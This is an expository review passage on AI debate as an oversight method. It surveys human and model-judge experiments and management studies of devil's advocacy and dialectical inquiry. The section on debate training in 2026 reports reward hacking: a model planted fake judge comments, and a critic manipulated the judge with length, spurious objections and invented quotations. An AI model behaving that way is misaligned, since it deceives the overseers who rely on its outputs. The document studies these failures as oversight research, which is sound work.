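The next year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that debate also had an advantage when the advocates were AI models. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate. To make it more persuasive, they generated 16 candidate arguments for each speech and had a model choose the one most likely to win over the judge. Debates ran for three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time, and each protocol had a total limit of 900 words. The judges included 21 trained humans as well as models.

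| Judge saw | Human judges | Model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Assigned consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | At least 89% | 92.5% |

(The human figure for the full story comes from the readers who originally tested the questions.)

Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = .001) and when they could question the advocates (p = .048). Asking questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates, even though the judge's questions seem to have drawn out the decisive evidence about Pashkov. Judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. Keeping only the verdicts on finished debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Someone supervising a model could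 therefore accept confident verdicts and send the others to an expert.

An opponent raised model judges' accuracy by 22 points but people's by only ten, mainly because a lone consultant easily misled model judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that an untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. An experiment with only model judges could therefore greatly overstate how much an opponent helps people.

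Assigned consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. A model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so people would probably have scored higher by accepting its answers than the 88% they reached by judging debates, although they would also have accepted all its mistakes.

Khan and colleagues then tested whether more persuasive advocates help or hurt. They built 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models and ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

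1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Each debater received one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is correct whenever the copy with the right answer wins, so the gap between the two ratings predicts the judge's accuracy. A gap of zero predicts 50% accuracy, and a gap of 200 points predicts 76%.

As debaters became more persuasive, the gap widened and the judge became more accurate. This fits the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these models and this task. By contrast, choosing the most persuasive arguments for consultants helped those with wrong answers more than those with right answers, and the judge became less accurate. The researchers suggest that chat models already argue well for the truth and badly against it, so they have more room to improve at deception.

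Both trends come from model judges, and nobody knows whether they would hold for human judges. The method also only selects among arguments a model would already write, so it provides little evidence about what a model might learn if developers trained it to win.

### Training a model to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate. They first taught Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate transcripts from the two earlier studies, then had it debate copies of itself on QuALITY. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts from those studies, partly to make it less likely to agree with a lone consultant.

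During training, the model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question. The researchers completed the debate after each speech to estimate how confident the judge would end up in that side. If r₁ and r₂ are the two confidence levels, they trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ controls how much a difference in confidence matters. The usual method records only which speech was better, while this one also uses how much better it was. The model never saw the right answers, so it was learning only to win.

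After this training, the judge was four percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained a consultant to persuade the same judge. This result is better evidence for debate than the trend in Khan's tournament, because the debating model could learn new ways to win. But the gain is small, and the judge was again a model, though tuned to imitate people.

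### A second side or a rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues also used three kinds of consultancy to separate the benefit of hearing a second side from that of hearing rebuttals. In single consultancy, the judge read the case of one assigned advocate. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluated the advocate for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge read both cases together.

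Double consultancy closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from showing the judge a case for each answer, which does not require the advocates to respond to each other.

Comparing double consultancy with debate gives a slightly inaccurate measure of the value of rebuttals, because the advocates' training also differed. The researchers trained debaters to win debates, but consultants only to persuade a judge who heard one side. Debaters may have learned to choose stronger evidence because an opponent would attack it. If so, some of the remaining gap between the two methods would come from better opening speeches. Double consultancy also did not improve as the advocates became more persuasive, so rebuttals, or training against an opponent, might matter more with stronger models.

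The small model's rebuttals may also have been too weak to help the judge. In one sample debate, about why a family is travelling through space, both debaters begin their second speeches by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The debater who claims that the family wants to make money then quotes the grandfather grumbling about a bad model of spacecraft, and treats this as proof.

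Human debaters gave better rebuttals, and Michael and colleagues argue that these made a difference. Their debaters quoted less of the story than consultants did, 3.5% compared with 5.8%, yet judges were more accurate with debate. The team suggests that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support each claim with a quotation. The judge in the Pashkov debate reasoned this way at the end. But the figures would fit equally well if a few quotations from each side were more informative than many from one side. Testing double consultancy with human advocates and judges would help settle this, but neither Michael's team nor Khan's did so.

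If most of the benefit comes from hearing a second side, the conference organizer could save effort by skipping the debate and asking two models for independent reports on the schedule. That would work best for faults the organizer can confirm without hearing the planner's reply, such as a double-booked speaker.

### Evidence the judge could have read

Some of debate's benefit on these tasks comes from showing judges passages they haven't read, and would disappear if they had read the whole story carefully.

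In Khan's experiment, human judges were 28 points more accurate with debate than with no help. They gained 18 of those points from a single consultant, who was wrong half the time. The other ten came with an opponent, but they may still reflect better access to evidence. Michael's team found that in 52% of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This was also the most common error in Khan's consultancies. An opponent fixes this by quoting the passage the other side left out, but a judge who could read or search the story might have found it alone.

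The results with the full story support the same conclusion. Careful readers answer at least 89% of these questions correctly, and judges who saw only a debate reached 88%. That is impressive for people who had read a few hundred words of a long story, but it only roughly matches an ordinary reader. Since a reader could gain at most about eleven points, the task is a weak test of whether debate would also help someone who already had all the evidence.

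Finding evidence doesn't fully explain debate's advantage, however. The questions needed more than a sentence or two of context, so someone had to explain how the passages fitted together. The line about the invoice appeared in both the consultancy and the debate, but its meaning was explained only in the debate. In 38% of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. To separate the effect of finding evidence from that of explaining it, researchers could give some judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. They could also give others the full story and enough time to read it, with and without a debate.

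Results have been less consistent when no text is hidden from the judge. Parrish's judges could skim the story, and debate did not help them significantly. Results with model judges were mixed, although *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows that an opponent can sometimes help them without supplying missing text. None of these results show how much debate would help a person who had read the whole text.

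In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a problem with obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater can't find the faulty step, in human debates mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. Michael and colleagues rarely saw this problem in their debates about stories, perhaps because a quotation could settle many of the disputes.

The quotations also stop a dishonest debater from making up a different plot. Khan and colleagues used software to mark each quotation as verified or unverified and told judges to trust only the verified ones. They limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can provide verified evidence, since a judge who has never seen the story could not otherwise tell an invented account from a true one. They suggest that debates about physics could rely on experimental data and debates about mathematics on simulators. Some knowledge is harder to verify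 this way. For example, an event planner who has run hundreds of conferences may sense that a schedule is too tight but be unable to point to any one fact that proves it.

Help with finding evidence is still valuable when the judge could read everything but doesn't have time. The organizer can see all 400 requirements but can check only 20. An opponent who quotes an unread requirement alongside the session that breaks it helps the organizer in much the same way as a debater who quotes from a hidden story helps a judge. The experiments on hidden texts are most relevant to plans with this kind of fault, and less relevant when the judge has read the whole plan but can't tell whether it will work.

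### Debate as training in 2026

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a way to train models on problems where the judge can see everything. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. It inserted comments pretending to come from the judge or the critic, and its approval kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%. A rebuttal round didn't help the standard judge, but it did help a judge weakened by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to short responses. The critic, however, often learned to manipulate the judge too.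 In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Even then, it learned to object to correct solutions despite instructions to confirm them, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, so slower training may account for some of the delay in reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which training also made the answerer more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They point out that Wells's team used easier problems, which the answerer and the judge could mostly handle before training. The judges in both projects were models, but a person reading critiques from a critic trained this way would face the same invented faults.

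## Debate before judges who already hold a view

Judges often have an opinion before they read any argument. An organizer who has always opened conferences with the keynote may distrust a schedule that puts it last, whatever reasons the model gives. A critique or explanation then has to change the minds of judges who start out wrong without swaying those who start out right.

To measure both, researchers ask for a verdict before the aid and again afterwards. A belief reversal is a switch from one answer to the other. Let a be the share of judges who are right at the start, b the share of mistaken judges who switch to the right answer, and h the share of correct judges who switch to the wrong one. Accuracy afterwards is

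a(1 − h) + (1 − a)b,

which is higher than before only if b/h > a/(1 − a). If half the judges start out right, the aid has to correct mistaken judges at a higher rate than it misleads correct ones. If 85% start out right, it has to correct them at more than 5.7 times that rate, because there are so few mistakes left to correct.

### Judges recruited for their beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges from an online pool of 650 people, selecting 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed the truth of 121 claims about the disease that experts had checked against journal articles.

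In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. They had three rounds and could cite sources the researchers supplied. The judge could question either copy. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after each session. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

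Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy (p < .01). Judges in the debate sessions were already 1.8 points more accurate at the start, so about eight points of the ten-point gap arose during the sessions.

| Judges | Aid | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
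| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

(The last two columns are shares of all sessions. Some of them follow from the published totals by subtraction.)

Debate corrected about as many mistaken verdicts as consultancy did, but it led far fewer judges to abandon correct ones. Having an opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting judges from bad arguments.

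In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The researchers conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, because its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and a non-significant 4.7 points for sceptical judges. But the leads differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and somewhat raised that of sceptical judges. Even that contrast is uncertain, because the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .13) in a regression that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person.

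Consultancy may have hurt mainstream judges more because they trusted the consultant more. Judging by the session counts, they accepted 71% of the consultant's wrong answers, while sceptical judges accepted 53%. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers (86% compared with 82%). Rahman and colleagues write that judges frequently resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but in those sessions judges switched to the consultant's side 60% of the time. Consultants who were right persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and consultants who were wrong persuaded 51% of those who had started out right.

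The experiment is a weaker test of mistaken beliefs than the recruitment suggests, because sceptical judges were mostly right about the claims before any session. They were correct about 61% of the time, compared with about 64% for mainstream judges. A general view about the pandemic has little bearing on specific questions, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Each person also judged several claims, so any statistical test that treats the 896 sessions as independent will overstate how certain the results are.

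### Confidence before and after

The judges' initial confidence in each claim measures more directly how firmly they held a view. Among judges who were initially wrong with at least 70% confidence, 33% switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who were initially wrong with 40% confidence or less, 62% switched after a debate and 54% after a consultancy. Most of the confidently wrong judges thus kept their answer after a debate, as Irving and colleagues had feared people might.

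Debate more clearly helped confident judges who started out right. After a debate, 13% of them gave up the correct answer, compared with 27% after a consultancy.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, better than the consultancy average. Judges who were more than 80% confident were overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Among mainstream judges who began and ended wrong, consultancy raised confidence by 20 points, twice the increase after debate.

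### A smaller lead on climate claims

In the published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about climate change as well as COVID-19. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The difference was about 10 points on the COVID-19 claims, so the 4-point figure appears to come from the climate claims.

The COVID-19 results show one way such a lead can shrink. If an opponent helps mostly by stopping wrong consultants from misleading people, it helps less when the consultant is rarely wrong. In a debate, someone always argues for the wrong answer. On the COVID-19 claims, judges accepted about 84% of the consultant's right answers and rejected about 37% of its wrong ones. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and those rates had stayed the same, judges would have scored about 79% instead of 60%, without judging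 any better. The lead could also change with the topic, for instance if people know more about one subject than another.

A judge who always agreed with that hypothetical consultant would score 90%. Debate judges with a four-point lead over consultancy judges would beat that score only if the consultancy judges scored more than 86%. At the COVID-19 rates, both groups would score below 90%.

### Unfamiliar science

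People may hold a view less firmly when they know little about the subject. Carro and colleagues tested this with ten scientific topics, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate in both debates and consultancies. Each person first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two narrower statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and decided the idea was not viable.

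The researchers wrote the pairs so that the false general belief would make the false narrow statement seem more plausible. Two-thirds of people's narrow answers matched their general belief. In the main debate group, judges with the wrong general belief started out right only 20% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. They were wrong at the start much more often than Rahman's sceptics.

Each person saw one dispute, and the analysis covers 507 people in five conditions. In three of the conditions, people answered the same question immediately before and after reading a debate, though in two of those three they then discussed it with others.

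| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 56 → 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 13.3% | 17.1% | 63 → 71 |
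| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 53 → 57 |

(These groups add up to 493 people. The sizes of the two discussion groups follow partly from the reported percentages.)

The reversals resemble those on COVID-19 claims. Consultancy and debate corrected mistaken judges about equally often, but consultancy misled more of the judges who had started out correct. Consultancy also raised people's confidence the most, without making them more accurate.

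The main debate group improved by 16.3 points (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), but it started unusually low, at 41.3%. If everyone had guessed again on a two-choice question, the group would be expected to rise to about 50% without learning anything. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because a score that is low partly by bad luck tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and it could account for a good part of the gain.

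Random switching probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. In this group, 23 people changed their answer. If they had switched at random, nine or ten of them would have gone from right to wrong, but only four did. A result this lopsided would happen by chance between one and two times in a hundred. People with the wrong general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44% correct, but after the debate they still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

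Members of the two discussion groups also read a debate and answered again before they talked to anyone, so their answers can be included in the estimate of debate's effect. Across the combined 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5%, which is near chance, to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The gain of about ten points is a better estimate of debate's effect here than the sixteen points in the headline result.

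The benefit may not extend to questions that were not debated. One group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about supersonic flights, they were asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the effect transferred, because this group and the main debate group scored within a point of each other. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to 13 points, which is wide enough to be consistent with no transfer.

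### Debate against consultancy

The only human conditions that Carro and colleagues report comparing directly are the two debate groups just described. Their finding of a significant gain after debate and no gain after consultancy therefore does not establish that debate was better than consultancy.

The group sizes are enough to run the missing test. After the sessions, 53 of 92 people in the debate group were right, compared with 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. The difference of 8.9 percentage points is not significant (95% interval about −6 to 24, p ≈ .25). Comparing how much each person changed accounts for the groups' different starting points and gives p ≈ .04 before any correction for multiple tests. But if the debate group started lower by chance, that test counts any recovery as an effect of debate. Even with all 324 people who answered again after a debate, the change doesn't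 differ clearly from the change after consultancy (p ≈ .1), mainly because only 80 people had a consultant.

The conditions also differed in format and pay, not only in the number of advocates. People in the debate groups read a finished transcript, while those in the consultancy group chatted with the consultant and had to think of questions about a subject they hardly knew. Average pay was £16.93 an hour in the main debate group and £11.48 in the consultancy group, so the two groups may not have made the same effort.

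These judges therefore did better after debate than in their first answers, and Rahman and colleagues provide the stronger evidence that debate helps more than an assigned consultant. Neither experiment shows whether the opponents need to respond to each other, because neither included double consultancy.

### Model judges on the same debates

When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 5.6 points (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 6.3 points, which was not significant (p = .068), and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, by 7.8 points (p = .041), so debate was not clearly worse for it than consultancy.

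The difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and people is smaller than these changes in accuracy suggest. After a debate, the model abandoned 10% of its right answers and corrected 18% of its wrong ones, while people in the main debate group abandoned 11% and corrected 35%. But the model began with 162 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so it had nearly six times as many answers to lose as to gain. If it had started at 41% and reversed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen by about six points. The rates might have been different, because the few mistakes a knowledgeable judge makes are probably the harder ones to correct. GPT-5.2 started with a similar accuracy but improved, correcting 13 of its 30 wrong answers and abandoning only two right ones.

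Small models had a more basic problem in that they tended to favor whichever side they read first. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, and Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83% and 42%. Much of the damage debate seems to do to these judges' accuracy comes from this preference, and a test that always used one order would have made debate look much better or much worse than it was.

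To imitate people with a mistaken view, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the false general belief. After a debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose from 20% to 44% for people who held the false belief. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the models' results are weak evidence of how open a mistaken person would be to argument.

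Rahman and colleagues had better results from imitating human judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as people's 70.1%. But it was not interchangeable with the human judges, because they gave the same verdict on only 68% of debated claims. Two judges with these accuracies would agree on 58% if their errors were independent. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so this experiment did not test a judge less capable than the debaters.

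### Several judges instead of one

Judges err in different ways, so combining their verdicts might help. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028) and were the largest in the experiment.

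Voting itself probably contributed only a few of those points. If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.59, roughly people's accuracy after a debate, the formula gives a group accuracy of 63%. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members when p is below one half, which may partly explain why the groups started so low and appeared to gain so much. The researchers formed these groups after collecting the data, so nobody took part in an actual panel.

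Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes under a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant. On this evidence, collecting separate votes would give a more reliable verdict than holding a meeting.

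Confidence still helped somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% kept only 28% of the verdicts and increased accuracy only to 75%. A supervisor who relied on the confident verdicts would therefore still accept a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

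Adding judges to a panel of models did not reliably improve its accuracy. A vote among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was not significantly more accurate than a vote among three, probably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When three copies had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority switched sides ten times as often as those in the majority. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006) in panels of seven that mixed models from different developers. These judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not have caused the gain.

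## Experiments on business plans with a devil's advocate

Most of the AI experiments so far used questions with a known answer. For more than fifty years, management researchers have studied how to present a business strategy to the people who must decide on it before anyone knows whether it will work. This is closer to the problem of reviewing a plan. The researchers compared three ways to present a strategy.

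In the expert approach, a planner recommends a strategy and states the assumptions behind it. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the recommendation and its assumptions. In dialectical inquiry, the decision-makers receive both the recommendation and a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. Suppose a planner recommends a larger hall for next year's conference because attendance grew this year. A devil's advocate might object that this year's tickets were half price. A counterplan might assume that attendance will fall and recommend a small hall with a video link.

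| Method | What decision-makers receive | Closest AI aid | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert approach | A plan and its assumptions | Self-explanation | The expert is a person or a script |
| Devil's advocacy | The plan and an attack on it | Critique | The critic must attack even a sound plan |
| Dialectical inquiry | The plan and a counterplan | Debate | In many experiments, neither side answers the other |

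Dialectical inquiry is closer to double consultancy or a two-sided explanation than to debate when neither side answers the other. Unlike in the AI experiments, participants in the experiments on all three methods usually wrote their own plan or made their own forecast instead of accepting or rejecting the one they saw, so these experiments don't measure false acceptance or false rejection rates.

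### Opposite plans from the same data

*A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969) argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest new, more relevant ones. Mason tried dialectical inquiry at a company he called RMK Abrasives.

*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Mason worked with two groups of top executives who held almost opposite views of how to run the company. A deadline left no time to test either view. Mason presented both sides himself, using ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, to show that every figure could support either plan. The executives then wrote a new plan.

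Mason's collaborator Ian Mitroff later described the method as a way to learn and to invent alternatives, rather than to pick the best option from a fixed list. A judge who can only accept or reject a plan may therefore benefit less from the method. If every figure fits both plans, the judge needs other evidence about the assumptions to tell which plan will work.

The early field studies also did not compare dialectical inquiry with anything else. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, noted that people generally liked the method but that nobody had shown it led to better performance or more effective plans.

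### Scoring predictions and profits

In the same year, Richard Cosier published an experiment that compared three planning aids by scoring people's judgments against outcomes. According to Chanin and Shapiro's *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (1982), participants predicted a company's price/earnings ratio (its share price divided by its earnings per share) from three cues: its current ratio (a measure of its ability to pay short-term bills), its inventory turnover and its ratio of debt to equity. Chanin and Shapiro summarise the results together with those of three related studies, reporting that dialectical inquiry did worse than devil's advocacy and the expert approach, or at best equally well.

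Psychologists call this kind of task multiple-cue probability learning, because people learn over repeated trials how the cues relate to the outcome. In a simple version,

outcome = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + e,

where the x's are the cues, the b's are the weights people have to learn, and e is random noise. The experimenter decides how much noise to add. If the cues explain 64% of the variation in outcomes, even someone who knows the weights exactly will make predictions that correlate only 0.8 with what happens. No critic could improve on that. Scoring many predictions averages out the luck, which is impossible with a single plan.

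In 1980, Charles Schwenk and Cosier gave the same kind of task to 96 business students. According to Simko, they suggested that a counterplan makes people choose between two contradictory plans, whereas a critique leads them to examine the expert's assumptions and form their own from the data. Suppose the expert's plan is based on debt lowering the ratio, and the counterplan on debt raising it by the same amount. Someone who averages the two will predict that debt has no effect, which is wrong if either plan is right. The model judges in Elasky and Nakasako's two-proposer debates may have made a related mistake when they assumed that one of two wrong solutions had to be correct.

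Schwenk added a fourth format in 1982, in which people received both a critique and a counterplan. The two formats with a critique outperformed the two without one, which suggests that the critique was the useful part. Chanin and Shapiro objected that dialectical inquiry should have included a critique. That is a fair objection to what the earlier experiments called dialectical inquiry, but a critique still appears to help.

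There are more serious reasons to doubt the prediction experiments. *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* (Schweiger and Finger, 1984) found signs that the order of presentation may have affected the results. Cosier himself found no significant overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980). The results of dialectical inquiry depended on the context of the decision, and the order in which people considered the contexts also mattered.

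Simko also describes a 1978 experiment by Cosier and colleagues that measured profits in a business game. In the game, 108 business students ran a small shop selling two products and made eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and promotion. After the second round, some received an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique and some a plan with a counterplan, while a control group received no advice. The researchers had set up three markets that worked differently, without telling the students. Students who received the critique earned more than those with the plan alone or the counterplan in all three markets, but more than the control group in only two. If the researchers divided the students evenly and each worked in one market, each combination of advice and market had only nine students.

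In another study that Simko describes, 84 MBA students made predictions with advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. They found the conflicting advice more helpful, but their predictions were no more accurate with it. As in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people were poor judges of what helped them.

Repeated trials may also have made critiques more useful than they would be for a single decision. Schwenk and Cosier thought critiques worked by sending people back to the data. If so, people needed data that could show the expert was wrong, and an organizer who approves a single conference schedule has no earlier rounds to learn from.

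### Weakening the expert's influence

*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) tested whether conflict makes people less likely to follow an expert. Participants read a case about a company, then proposed strategies and made recommendations. They received the expert, devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry treatment, in writing or on videotape, while a control group received no help. Devil's advocacy reduced the effect of the expert's report on people's final recommendations, but dialectical inquiry did not.

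This is one of the most direct measures of deference in this research. But following the expert less is an improvement only when the expert is wrong, and the case had no later outcome to show whether the expert was. A devil's advocate could also lead people to reject sound plans, much as two-sided explanations led them to reject correct answers.

The effects on the number of ideas were mixed. People who read the devil's advocate's text produced more strategic alternatives than those who read the expert's report or the dialectical text. But they produced fewer alternatives for functional areas, such as marketing or finance, than people with no help, as did people who watched the expert or dialectical videotapes. A critique might draw attention to the main choice and away from the details. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, since seven groups allow 21 pairwise comparisons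 on each outcome, and about one of these would be significant at the 5% level even if no treatment had any effect.

### Groups that argue before deciding

In Cosier and Schwenk's experiments, people read or watched material the researchers had prepared. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups do the arguing themselves. According to Simko, MBA students in their 1986 experiment analysed a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which the group works towards agreement and nobody is assigned to argue against it. Management educators and researchers then rated each group's recommendations and assumptions.

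Both conflict methods led to higher ratings than consensus. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions. But consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision. A critic who improves a team's plan could therefore make the team less committed to carrying it out.

The comparison with consensus had no expert condition, so it can't show whether a critique is better than a planner's own explanation. The ratings may also have favoured the conflict methods. A group that has practised stating and attacking assumptions will probably write a better list of them, and raters may score that list higher whether or not the strategy would have worked.

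Later studies agree more on whether conflict helps than on which form works best. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning and again found that both conflict methods led to better decisions than consensus, so the benefit is not limited to students. But Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite of the 1986 result on assumptions. Their 25 groups produced better assumptions with devil's advocacy than with dialectical inquiry, although they took longer to write their plans.

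The form of the counterplan probably also matters. Simko reports that Cosier and John Aplin mailed a case and a committee report to planners at the United Way of America, a charity, and asked them to write plans. Planners who had received a counterplan got the most consistently low ratings from judges, who said their plans took too few risks. These planners worked alone, so the result is weak evidence about live debate. It is more relevant to an organizer who reads two opposing AI-written plans.

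### A simulated company

A business game can simulate how a plan would turn out, which expert ratings can't show. Chanin and Shapiro divided 200 final-year students into 51 companies, which competed over 12 simulated quarters. In one group, three vice presidents in each company prepared separate plans based on conflicting assumptions, debated them and agreed on a final plan. A second group used devil's advocacy, and in a third, the control group, each company chose its own way of working.

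The companies that debated earned at least $1 million, compared with $808,000 for those using devil's advocacy and $438,000 for the control group. Both groups were significantly more profitable than the control group. The debating companies also sold more units than those using devil's advocacy (635,000 versus 599,000) and had lower unit costs ($27.64 versus $28.80), but the differences between the two methods were not consistently significant overall.

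Chanin and Shapiro assigned each method to two whole classes, and each simulated market seems to have contained teams using only one method. A team's profit therefore depended partly on how well its classmates competed. Tests that treat the 51 companies as independent will overstate how certain the results are. Debate also had the most detailed procedure and strict time limits, while devil's advocacy had a looser one and the control group had none. Some of the benefit may have come from having a procedure at all.

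Simko ran a similar game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. Dialectical inquiry and a new variant of it both outperformed consensus. The variant did about as well as the original, and its participants perceived significantly less conflict. If this also holds for AI advice, a debate may be useful without being hostile.

### Combining the studies

By the late 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry worked better. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) statistically combined the results of existing studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to Simko, Schwenk concluded that neither method was better for introducing conflict into strategic decisions.

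The evidence favours critique more when the comparison is with an expert's plan alone. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research had shown both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry to improve group performance over an expert's plan alone. In their own experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better recommendation than groups given either an expert's plan or dialectical inquiry. If an expert's plan is a fair stand-in for a self-explanation, this is some evidence that a critique helps people more. But the groups were choosing among solutions they had developed, and a critic can help with that in more ways than with a decision to accept or reject one plan.

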